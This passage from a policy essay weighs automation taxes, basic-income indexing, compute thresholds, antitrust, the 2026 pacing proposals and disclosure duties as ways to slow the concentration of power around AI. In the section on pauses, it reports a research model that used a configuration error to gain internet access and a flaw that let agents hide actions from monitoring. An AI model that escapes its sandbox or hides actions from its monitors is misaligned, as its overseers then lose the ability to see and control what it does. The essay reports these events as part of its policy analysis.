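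But these are proposals, and the claim is about what governments and companies actually do. Nabavi and Browne wrote in 2022, when, they noted, no strong and unified regulation existed. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which sets product standards, bans some uses outright (level 5) and requires companies to disclose certain information (level 6). The claim could still be true of money and staff, for example if companies spend far more on adjusting models than on anything else. Testing that would require counting budgets as well as laws.

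## Parameters: automation taxes, transfers and compute thresholds

Numbers are usually the easiest part of a policy for a government to change. Three come up often in debates about AI: the tax rate on machines that replace workers, the size of payments to people who lose their wages, and the amount of computing above which special rules apply to an AI model. Each stays where the law sets it while AI gets cheaper, the economy grows and training methods improve, so a number that looks ambitious when the law passes can have very little effect a few years later.

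### What an automation tax would do

An automation tax acts on the rate at which work moves from people to machines. The case for one starts with the gap between existing taxes on labour and on equipment. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They estimate that the rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

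This gap can distort a firm's choice. In a hypothetical task, a worker costs the firm $100, including $30 in tax, and a machine costs $97, including $5 in tax. The firm saves $3 by buying the machine. But the machine uses $92 of labour and materials, while the worker would have done the job for $70. If the worker finds no other job, society spends $22 more for the same result and the government loses $25 in tax.

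Acemoglu and his co-authors use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces people but saves little. They calculate that the best tax rates, 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital, would raise employment by 4.02 per cent. If those rates are not feasible, they recommend an automation tax of 10.15 per cent, so that firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. This tax would raise employment by 1.14 per cent and labour's share of income by 1.93 percentage points.

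Two other studies focus on inequality instead of employment, and recommend lower rates. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in non-routine jobs more productive. In the 2020 revision, the best tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older routine workers who can no longer change occupation. After they retire, supporting routine wages would mainly discourage young people from training for other work.

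Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate the best tax on robots from measurements of how industrial robots changed American wages at different levels of income, without assumptions about how robots and people divide up the work. In a draft from April 2022, they put the tax between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the published version puts it between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also find that the tax might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would have less effect on inequality.

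Neither result clearly applies to AI. The first depends on young people being able to train for an occupation safe from automation, but AI systems already do non-routine work such as programming. The second relies on evidence about factory robots, some of it from as early as 1990. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models AI that takes over cognitive work and finds that taxing it becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. The paper suggests this could happen soon.

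### Would the tax replace lost revenue?

Bill Gates has argued since 2017 that a robot should pay tax much as the worker it replaces did, so that the government doesn't lose revenue. Rebelo and his co-authors reply that, in their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no loss to make up.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, agree that revenue would rise, but calculate that it would rise more slowly than the economy. European Union countries tax labour at 37 per cent on average and capital at 19.6 per cent, so revenue lags when income moves from workers to owners. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. If public services expand with demand, the budget deficit grows by 0.87 per cent of value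 added (roughly, the economy's output). If the government freezes services, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 per cent of value added. So the answer to Gates depends on whether voters would accept frozen public services while private consumption rose by 17 per cent.

These scenarios assume that everyone who wants a job still has one. A RAND brief from November 2026, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), varies that assumption for the United States in a scenario where AI displaces 10 per cent of employment. Federal revenue rises by 1 per cent of GDP if the displaced workers find new jobs and AI companies can charge monopoly prices, but falls by 1.6 per cent if the workers find none and competition makes AI cheap.

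### The case against

Opponents say that an automation tax would make a country poorer. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that Acemoglu and his co-authors ignore the useful work that supermarket cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them. In the invented task, the machine is a gain instead of a waste if the worker moves to an equally productive job. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, predicts that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Both objections assume that displaced people will find comparable work, which is reasonable for supermarket cashiers replaced by self-checkout but much less reasonable when AI also competes for the next job.

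Production can also move abroad. In a comment published with the study by Acemoglu and colleagues, Lawrence Katz cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition, but not in others. Taxing automation in those industries could destroy the jobs the tax was meant to protect. Another commentator, Eric Zwick, doubts the study's assumption that the supply of capital responds to tax about as much as the supply of labour does. The study uses 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour, but one estimate for capital, based on an earlier American tax break, ranges from 6 to 14. If capital responds that strongly, the best tax on it is much lower.

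It also matters which country collects the tax, because many European firms will rent AI from American companies. Bastani and colleagues calculate that the deficit worsens by 2.9 per cent of value added if foreign investors own all the new capital and pay tax only at home. If they pay tax where the capital operates and services keep up with demand, it worsens by 0.8 per cent.

The hardest practical problem is defining automation. The same software may help one employee and replace another, and tax officials can't easily tell which. Katz expects firms to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. Zwick points out that firms already relabel property to claim a simpler tax break for short-lived equipment. The consultants who help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment have their own professional society and code of ethics.

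A tax on tokens would not require governments to determine who lost a job to AI. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that providers count to measure and bill the use of language models. *Position*, a 2026 paper in favour of token taxes, argues that governments could collect them at the point of sale and so raise revenue where people use AI. But National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* notes that less efficient models generate far more tokens for the same task, so the tax would depend on the choice of model as well as the work done. A token tax would also apply at the same rate whether a translator uses AI to check her work or an agency uses it to replace her.

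### Proposals and their timing

Some politicians and companies now support such taxes. *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, describes US senator Ruben Gallego's plan for a 10 per cent excise on data centres' revenue and a robot tax, with a token tax under consideration. The money would pay for public works jobs. City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'* reports that OpenAI has called for more reliance on capital taxes, including a tax on automated labour.

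Supporters of robot taxes disagree about when to start them. CNews' *Российский профсоюз просит ввести «налог на роботов» для поддержки людей* (2026) reports that a Russian union of platform workers wants the government to subsidise industrial robots until 2030 and tax them afterwards. The union argues that an early tax would cause stagnation and leave no economic base for social protection. Its plan would more than triple the number of robots per worker before the tax began.

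The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, recommends the opposite order for self-driving cars. It wants a per-mile charge in place before the cars are common enough for strong opposition to form. Realtid's *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* reports a proposed rate of about 88 pence a mile, which could raise £47 billion a year by 2050. Wayve, a British self-driving technology company, says the charge would punish a promising industry.

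If the aim is to protect people's influence, the British order is safer. An industry that has grown with subsidies has more money to resist a tax, and the drivers who would have campaigned for the tax may have left the trade.

### How much time a tax buys

An automation tax delays the moment when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, but the delay is shorter the faster the machine's price is falling. Suppose a tax adds 10 per cent to the cost of using AI for a task. If that cost falls by 20 per cent a year, the tax delays automation by about five months. If the cost halves every year, the delay is about seven weeks. To delay automation indefinitely, the government would have to raise the rate every year as fast as the price fell.

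A modest tax can have more effect where AI is only slightly cheaper than people and the gap is likely to stay small, for example because someone has to check the AI's work. If the tax keeps most firms from switching to AI, students still see a career in the field and courses stay open. This would weaken the loop in which the loss of human skills makes the next switch easier. No study appears to have identified occupations where this would happen.

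A different tax might matter at a later stage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy in which AI first displaces labour and then absorbs a growing share of resources itself. They think consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue in the first stage. In the second, people consume too small a share of output for those taxes to be enough, so the government has to tax autonomous AI systems directly. They compare this to harvesting, because the more the government takes now, the less remains to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value the future.

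This kind of tax could change a loop's direction. Suppose AI-run businesses earn 12 per cent a year on their assets and reinvest all of it, while the economy grows at 8 per cent.

| Tax on returns | Growth of AI-run assets per year | Their share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 12 per cent | Rises |
| 20 per cent | 9.6 per cent | Rises |
| 30 per cent | 8.4 per cent | Rises slowly |
| 40 per cent | 7.2 per cent | Falls |

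The turning point is a tax rate of one third. Someone who saw only the first three rows might conclude that the tax doesn't work. The example holds economic growth fixed, although a high tax would probably slow it. In practice, nobody would know the turning point in advance.

### Transfers: work and political survival

The size of a transfer determines how much of the economy's output people can buy without a wage. A transfer that grew as fast as the economy would also give companies some reason to keep serving people, but it would not keep the government dependent on its citizens' taxes.

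In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt and colleagues report on a trial relevant to the common fear that people who receive money will stop working. The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. They worked between one and two hours less a week than 2,000 people who received $50 a month.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a permanent yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They found no effect on overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

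These results suggest that moderate payments don't cause people to stop working in large numbers. But the recipients in both places could still earn a wage, and the Alaskan dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Neither study can show how people would live, or what skills they would keep, if the payment were most of their income and few jobs were left.

Alaska's experience is more informative about politics. The dividend is very popular, and the state has paid it every year for more than four decades. For most of that time, a formula based on the fund's earnings determined the amount. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money, which cut each resident's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Since then, the legislature has set the amount each year instead of following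 the formula, and it has usually paid less than the formula would have given.

### Why indexing matters more than the opening level

Campaigns for a basic income tend to focus on its initial size, but in a fast-growing economy the rule for raising it will soon matter more. The next table illustrates this for a transfer that starts at 20 per cent of output, assuming that output grows by 10 per cent a year and wages by 3 per cent, both after inflation.

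| The payment rises with | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 12.4 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Wages | 14.4 per cent | 10.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| Output | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

If a transfer starts at 20 per cent of output and is indexed to prices, and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the transfer falls to 10 per cent of output after about seven years, although recipients can still buy as much as on the first day. If a campaign won a transfer of 30 per cent instead, it would fall to 20 per cent in a little over four years. Growth of 10 per cent is far above anything rich countries have sustained, but at 3 per cent the transfer's share of output still halves in about 23 years.

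Governments have a motive to choose the less generous indexing rules. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, cash benefits in the European Union start at 17.6 per cent of value added. That share falls by about 2 percentage points if governments raise benefits only with prices, and by 1.5 points if benefits follow wages. Automation worsens the deficit by 0.87 points, which is less than either fall. A finance minister could therefore close the gap without announcing a cut, by leaving the indexing rule alone while pensioners and unemployed people fell behind everyone else.

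Price indexing can also fail to protect people from poverty. Suppose that housing and food make up 40 per cent of the official price index and their prices rise 6 per cent in a year, while the price of everything else falls 4 per cent because AI produces it. The index doesn't change, so the payment stays the same. A recipient who spends nearly all of the payment on rent and food is about 6 per cent worse off. A government could guard against this by indexing the payment to the prices of what its recipients actually buy.

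Public ownership is another way to tie payments to growth. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. If the companies grew faster than the economy, the public's holding would grow with them. The shares could also lose value, and a legislature short of money could spend the dividends on something else, as in Alaska.

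### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines how many AI models an oversight system covers. It is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough measure of what the model can do. The two best-known thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

| | European Union, AI Act | California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
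| What it triggers | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. |
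| How it can change | The Commission can amend the threshold, and can add models below it to the list. | A state agency reviews the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. |

As training methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less strict. If efficiency improves threefold a year, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about two years. At sixfold a year, they would do so in 16 months. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and neither law counts those operations.

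Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. As more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators have to spend time on them. A legislature would have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering models with dangerous abilities, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced ones. People who disagree about the right number may therefore disagree about what the law is for.

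Defenders of compute thresholds know that the measure is crude. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then rely on other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can partly check it, and measuring it costs far less than testing every model for dangerous abilities. This defense is convincing if someone keeps the thresholds up to date. The Commission is better placed to do this than California's agency, which can only make recommendations.

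Even an up-to-date threshold would do little about gradual disempowerment. Both laws are mainly concerned with severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of control over the AI. A welfare office can use a less capable model to recommend refusing a claim, and a translation agency may prefer a small, cheap one. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ would cover more models, but their developers would have no duty to preserve anyone's skills or bargaining power. The threshold could affect those loops only if legislators attached different duties to it.

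### When a number is worth the fight

Changing a parameter is worth the effort when the direct benefit is large enough. A transfer that keeps millions of people out of poverty meets that standard even if it leaves every feedback loop unchanged. A campaign that promises to slow disempowerment also has to show that the change is large compared with the price gap or growth rate it acts on, and that it will stay large. The law should therefore include an indexing rule from the start, because opponents find it easier to let a number become outdated than to repeal it.

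A temporary effect can also be enough if the campaign can use the time. A seven-week delay would barely help a translator, but a five-year delay might let a profession negotiate rules on AI while employers still need its members.

It is easy to miss when these policies fail, because they can still meet their immediate targets. An automation tax may bring in the expected revenue while people's share of the work falls just as fast in taxed industries as in untaxed ones. A transfer may rise every year while households' share of total spending shrinks. Developers may file every report that a compute threshold requires while public offices hand more decisions to models below the threshold. Supporters should agree before the vote which of these trends they expect the policy to change, by how much and by when.

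In 2017, South Korea's government announced that it would reduce a tax break for firms that invest in automation by up to two percentage points. Newspapers around the world called this the first robot tax, but it was a small change. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the country had about 700 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers that year, and more than 1,000 by 2023. The number might have risen faster without the change.

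## Slowing reinforcing loops or strengthening balancing ones

Levels 7 and 8 of Meadows' list, which rank above taxes and thresholds, concern the strength of feedback loops. She ranked slowing a reinforcing loop (level 7) above strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it (level 8), because balancing loops have limits and delays, and slower growth gives them time to work. She compared this to driving too fast, when slowing down makes more sense than asking for better brakes.

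A government worried about the influence of large AI companies could slow the reinforcing loop by limiting how fast they grow, or strengthen a balancing loop by giving courts and regulators more power over companies that have grown too much.

### What delay does to a correction

An illustrative calculation shows when Meadows' order holds. Let *x* be the amount by which the companies' influence exceeds the level people accept, measured for instance by market share. The excess grows at a rate *g* a year, and institutions reduce it at a rate *b*. If they always know its current size:

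d*x*/d*t* = *gx* − *bx*

When there is no delay, only the difference between *g* and *b* matters here, so the two levels are equivalent. With *g* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.40, the excess shrinks at 5 per cent a year. Lowering *g* by 0.10 or raising *b* by 0.10 increases this rate to 15 per cent.

Real institutions act on old information. A regulator may read last year's accounts and then spend another year on an investigation. If the information is *T* years old, the equation becomes:

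d*x*/d*t* = *gx*(*t*) − *bx*(*t* − *T*)

The correction now works only if *b* is greater than *g* and *T* is below a limit:

*T*<sub>max</sub> = arccos(*g*/*b*) / √(*b*² − *g*²)

At the limit, the excess rises and falls in swings of constant size. Substituting a wave of frequency ω into the equation gives *g* = *b* cos ω*T* and ω = *b* sin ω*T*, and solving for *T* gives the formula, with the angle in radians.

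| | *g* | *b* | Oldest information that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.6 years |
| Slower growth | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.9 years |
| Stronger correction | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2.2 years |

A regulator with information two and a half years old would succeed at the starting point. It would still succeed if growth slowed, but would fail if it became tougher instead.

This happens because a late regulator pushes hardest after the problem has peaked. The excess may be nearly gone by then, but the regulator keeps pushing and drives the companies well below the accepted level. The reinforcing loop then speeds the decline, because companies that lose revenue also lose investment. The regulator notices this late too and relaxes for too long, so the next upswing is larger than the last. A stronger correction makes every overshoot bigger, just as turning a shower tap further while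 the hot water is still in the pipe makes the shower even hotter when it arrives.

Strengthening the correction cannot raise the longest workable delay above 1/*g*, which is just under 2.9 years at a growth rate of 0.35 and 4 years at 0.25. A correction therefore cannot work if the excess, left alone, would double in less than about 70 per cent of the delay. In that case, only slower growth or more recent information will help.

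So Meadows' order holds in this model when institutions are slow compared with the growth they have to correct. When their information is up to date, the group can choose whichever measure is easier. The calculation compares equal changes in *g* and *b*, although one may be far harder to achieve than the other.

### Skills and reliance on AI

The same choice arises in the loop where people who rely on AI lose skill and then rely on it more. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that separates measures that weaken this loop from those that oppose it.

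People in the model either work alone or use AI, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. The benefit of working alone is proportional to skill, which rises towards 1 with practice. AI gives every user the same benefit, minus a penalty that grows with the number of users, because AI-assisted work looks alike and loses originality. AI users' skill declines towards a floor, η.

Let *w* be what a fully skilled person earns alone, *c* the strength of the penalty, and *m* the rate at which people switch for no particular reason. In the simpler version of the model, two stable states are possible when:

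*w*(1 − η) − *c* > 8*m*

The first term is the reinforcing effect of lost skill, and *c* is the opposing force. In one state, few people use AI and average skill is high. In the other, most people use it and average skill is low. With the paper's values (*w* = 1, η = 0, *c* = 0.25, *m* = 0.002), the left side is 0.75 and the right side is only 0.016.

The second state is easier to enter than to leave, a property physicists call hysteresis. As the benefit of AI rises slowly, few people use it until the benefit reaches 0.925, when most people switch to it. They switch back only if the benefit falls to 0.325. A policy that made AI slightly less attractive could prevent the switch, but reversing it would require cutting the benefit by about 65 per cent.

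The gap is much narrower when the model tracks each person's skill separately. If skills change about as fast as people change their minds, the two points are 0.96 and 0.79. People who keep working alone stay skilled, so working alone remains worthwhile for them even when average skill falls. But the population may then split into experts and people who can do little without AI.

Tools that make users work out the answer themselves would raise η and weaken the reinforcing loop. Rewarding original work would raise *c*. In the simpler version, equal changes in η and *c* have the same effect, as they do in the equation without delay. Raising η alone would remove the second stable state only if AI users kept about 73 per cent of full skill.

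With individual skills, a step in *c* can have twice the effect of an equal step in η. Meadows ranks the two the other way round, but her reason for preferring level 7 doesn't apply here because the penalty in the model acts immediately.

Making AI's output more varied weakens the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the point at which people switch back then falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while the point at which they switch to AI barely moves, from 0.96 to 0.95.

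Frigerio and colleagues chose these values to show how the mechanism works and did not fit them to data, so the thresholds aren't forecasts. The model also holds AI's performance fixed and assumes that people can always recover their skills with practice. If they can't, the return would be harder than in the model.

### Three loops that concentrate influence

Several reinforcing loops could concentrate influence in a few AI companies. In the most familiar one, revenue pays for computing power, which makes better models, which earn more revenue. Investors speed this up by paying in advance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest public share sale in history.

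But having more money has not reliably put a company ahead. Google was far richer than OpenAI in 2022, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT first and won the larger audience. Investors can also fund a leader's rivals, which may help them catch up.

AI can also speed up research on AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He runs Anthropic, so he has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but he also has an interest in whether people think its models are powerful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that progress was nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

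Doubling the speed of research is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating. If the next advance takes twice as much research as the last, the doubled speed only keeps progress steady. Researchers' own impressions of their speed are also a poor guide. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's speed, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to surveys.

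Wealth can also buy lobbying, which can produce rules that protect wealth. The events of late 2026 fit this loop badly, at least on the surface. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies publicly asked for limits on their own work in September, but eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies' great wealth did not quickly get them the rules they had asked for, perhaps because they pushed less hard in their lobbying than in public, or because other interests outspent them.

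Nobody has measured the gain of any of these loops well enough to put a number on *g*.

### Antitrust and progressive taxes

Antitrust law can reduce the gain of the revenue loop by making size less of an advantage. The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 for monopolising internet search. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and in September 2025 he restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Sharing data reduces the gain because a search engine with more users normally collects more data, which attracts still more users.

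The Google case took nearly five years to reach a remedy, and the market changed in the meantime. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In a case that began in December 2020, another judge found in November 2025 that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking, since it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. These outcomes suggest that the reinforcing loops were weaker than the government had feared. They also show that a remedy can arrive after the problem it was meant to fix has changed.

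The Google case blurs Meadows' distinction between slowing reinforcing loops and strengthening balancing ones, because a court had to notice the excess before it could order the reinforcing loop slowed. Many measures that slow reinforcing loops reach companies only through a balancing loop, so they are subject to its delay.

A progressive tax avoids this delay once it exists, because it applies every year without anyone having to bring a new case, but introducing the tax can take a long time. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and supporters took until 1913 to amend the constitution to allow one. Congress then raised the top rate from 7 per cent to 77 per cent within five years to pay for the First World War. A country that already taxes large fortunes progressively can therefore respond much faster than one without such a tax.

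### The attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They asked for this because, they said, no company or country wants to slow down alone.

Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes competition, the profit motive and White House resistance as obstacles to acting on this agreement.

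In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic also voluntarily began a small version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that an agency could extend the wait, and that companies could still use the new model for safety work during it.

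In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in his view Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement would run through six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would total about 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

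Even these totals are too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The time lost is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed / new speed). The research speeds in this table are illustrative, with the speed of unaided research set to 1.

| Speed with the old model | Speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
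| 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 days | 9 days |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 7 days | 45 days |

A company loses little by waiting when each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and much more when the improvement is large. Since large improvements are a sign of a strong loop, waiting periods have more effect when the loop is strong. But the waits would have to be much longer than 14 days to make a noticeable difference in either case. An automation tax, by contrast, matters less the faster AI gets cheaper.

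Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued. The delay was a direct attempt to slow growth. OpenAI's pause in September instead corrected a failure, in which a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

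OpenAI's pause shows that a balancing loop can act quickly when the people who see the problem can also stop the work. The pause also depended on OpenAI noticing the failure and choosing to act. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, later described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

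Amodei hopes that competition will spread such measures, because people who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down why. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators access, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law. Amodei concedes that a company that has to stay near the front to influence its rivals also pushes them to go faster.

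The White House adviser David Sacks objects that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small firms can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. That largely answers the objection for firms that merely adapt existing models, but not for a start-up that wants to become a frontier company.

Slowing AI also conflicts with preventing concentration. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate on safety. Pacing requires rivals to agree not to compete, which antitrust authorities normally try to prevent. Amodei also presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to gain time without losing their commercial advantage. If he is right, the same companies would stay ahead. Pacing would give people longer to prepare for more capable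 AI, but it would not reduce the influence those companies already have, or stop a welfare office from delegating more claims to the models it already uses.

### How long corrections take

Balancing institutions respond with delays of months to years. The table's last column applies the 70 per cent rule. Meeting the rule is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it.

| Institution | Case | Delay | The problem must take longer than this to double |
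|---|---|---|---|
| Union | US screenwriters' agreement on AI, September 2023 | 10 months after the release of ChatGPT | 7 months |
| Election | A government with a four-year term | 2 years on average | 17 months |
| Legislature and regulator | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 27 months |
| Court | Google search case, from lawsuit to remedy | 4 years 10 months | 40 months |

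These figures measure different kinds of delay, so the comparison is rough. The figure for elections assumes that a problem is equally likely to appear at any point in the term, and leaves out the time a new government needs to pass a law. Most duties in the AI Act took effect later than the Act itself. Once a law is in force, though, a regulator can deal with later cases faster than the first.

The screenwriters acted quickly because they saw the threat in their own work and could strike without anyone's permission. They stopped work for 148 days, and the studios still needed them. If AI had already been able to write the scripts, acting sooner would not have helped.

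Adding investigators to a slow institution strengthens the correction if they shorten cases, because reducing *T* always helps in the model. Larger fines raise *b*, which can make the result worse if cases stay just as slow. A group that wants better balancing loops should therefore ask first for faster access to data, interim orders and fixed deadlines.

### When correction is the better choice

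Slowing a reinforcing loop requires identifying the right loop in advance. A government might tax large fortunes to stop a few companies from dominating, then find that AI-assisted research, not wealth, was driving their growth. A competition authority that watches market share would respond whichever loop was responsible, and it wouldn't need to forecast the growth rate. With *b* at 0.40 and no delay, a correction can contain any growth rate below 0.40, even if everyone expected 0.20.

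Slowing growth also doesn't reverse it, so some institution still has to bring the excess down. If nothing opposes the excess, lowering *g* from 0.35 to 0.25 only lengthens its doubling time from two years to just under three.

The two approaches also differ in the harm they do if they turn out to be mistaken. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, slowing it down would lead to more deaths. Those deaths would occur whether or not the feared harm would ever have happened, whereas a balancing loop does little until something goes wrong.

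This advantage depends on being able to repair the harm afterwards. A court can cancel an exclusive contract, and a company can stop a training run. Lost skill and bargaining power are harder to restore. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, people go back to working alone only after the benefit of AI has fallen well below the point at which they adopted it. For such harms, the group should try to slow the loop early, even though nobody can yet say how strong it is.

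## Information: what disclosure duties achieve

People can slow a feedback loop early only if they notice it, and the companies and offices that adopt AI usually know more about its effects than the people affected. Meadows thought changing information flows (level 6) could do more than adjusting an existing loop, because a fact that reaches someone able to act on it can create a new loop.

Legislators often try to create such loops through targeted transparency, a legal duty to publish specific facts so that the people who use them will change the publisher's behaviour. These duties cost governments little and forbid nothing, so they are easier to pass than most rules. But Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen such policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

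### From a published fact to a change in behaviour

Los Angeles County makes restaurants display the A, B or C grade from their hygiene inspection. The idea is that diners avoid restaurants with low grades, and owners notice the lost revenue and clean their kitchens. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe this as a cycle in which a discloser publishes a fact, users act on it, and the discloser responds, so the cycle breaks if any step fails.

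| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The organisation publishes accurate facts | Few people witness a medical error, so hospitals can leave it out of their reports |
| Users notice and understand them | Many shoppers don't know what a calorie or a carbohydrate is |
| Users act | Workers who learn that their workplace is hazardous may have no other job to go to |
| The organisation notices | A candidate can't tell whether voters objected to the campaign's donors or to something else |
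| The organisation responds as intended | A factory replaces a listed chemical with an unlisted one that may be more toxic |

The last failure is easy to mistake for success, because people's behaviour does change. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers use a label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has an effect, but it doesn't reduce heart disease.

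Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) conclude in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that the most important condition for effective disclosure is that the information becomes part of the everyday routines of both users and disclosers. Diners see a grade in a restaurant window as they choose where to eat. Hospital safety ratings rarely reach patients when they are choosing a hospital, and patients often have little choice because where they go depends on their insurance and the nearest ambulance.

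### The toxic release register

A 1986 US law required manufacturers to report the amounts of about 300 toxic chemicals that each plant released, and made the figures public in what became the Toxic Release Inventory. Meadows wrote that emissions had dropped by 40 per cent by 1990, although the law set no limits on them, and she attributed the drop mainly to corporate shame.

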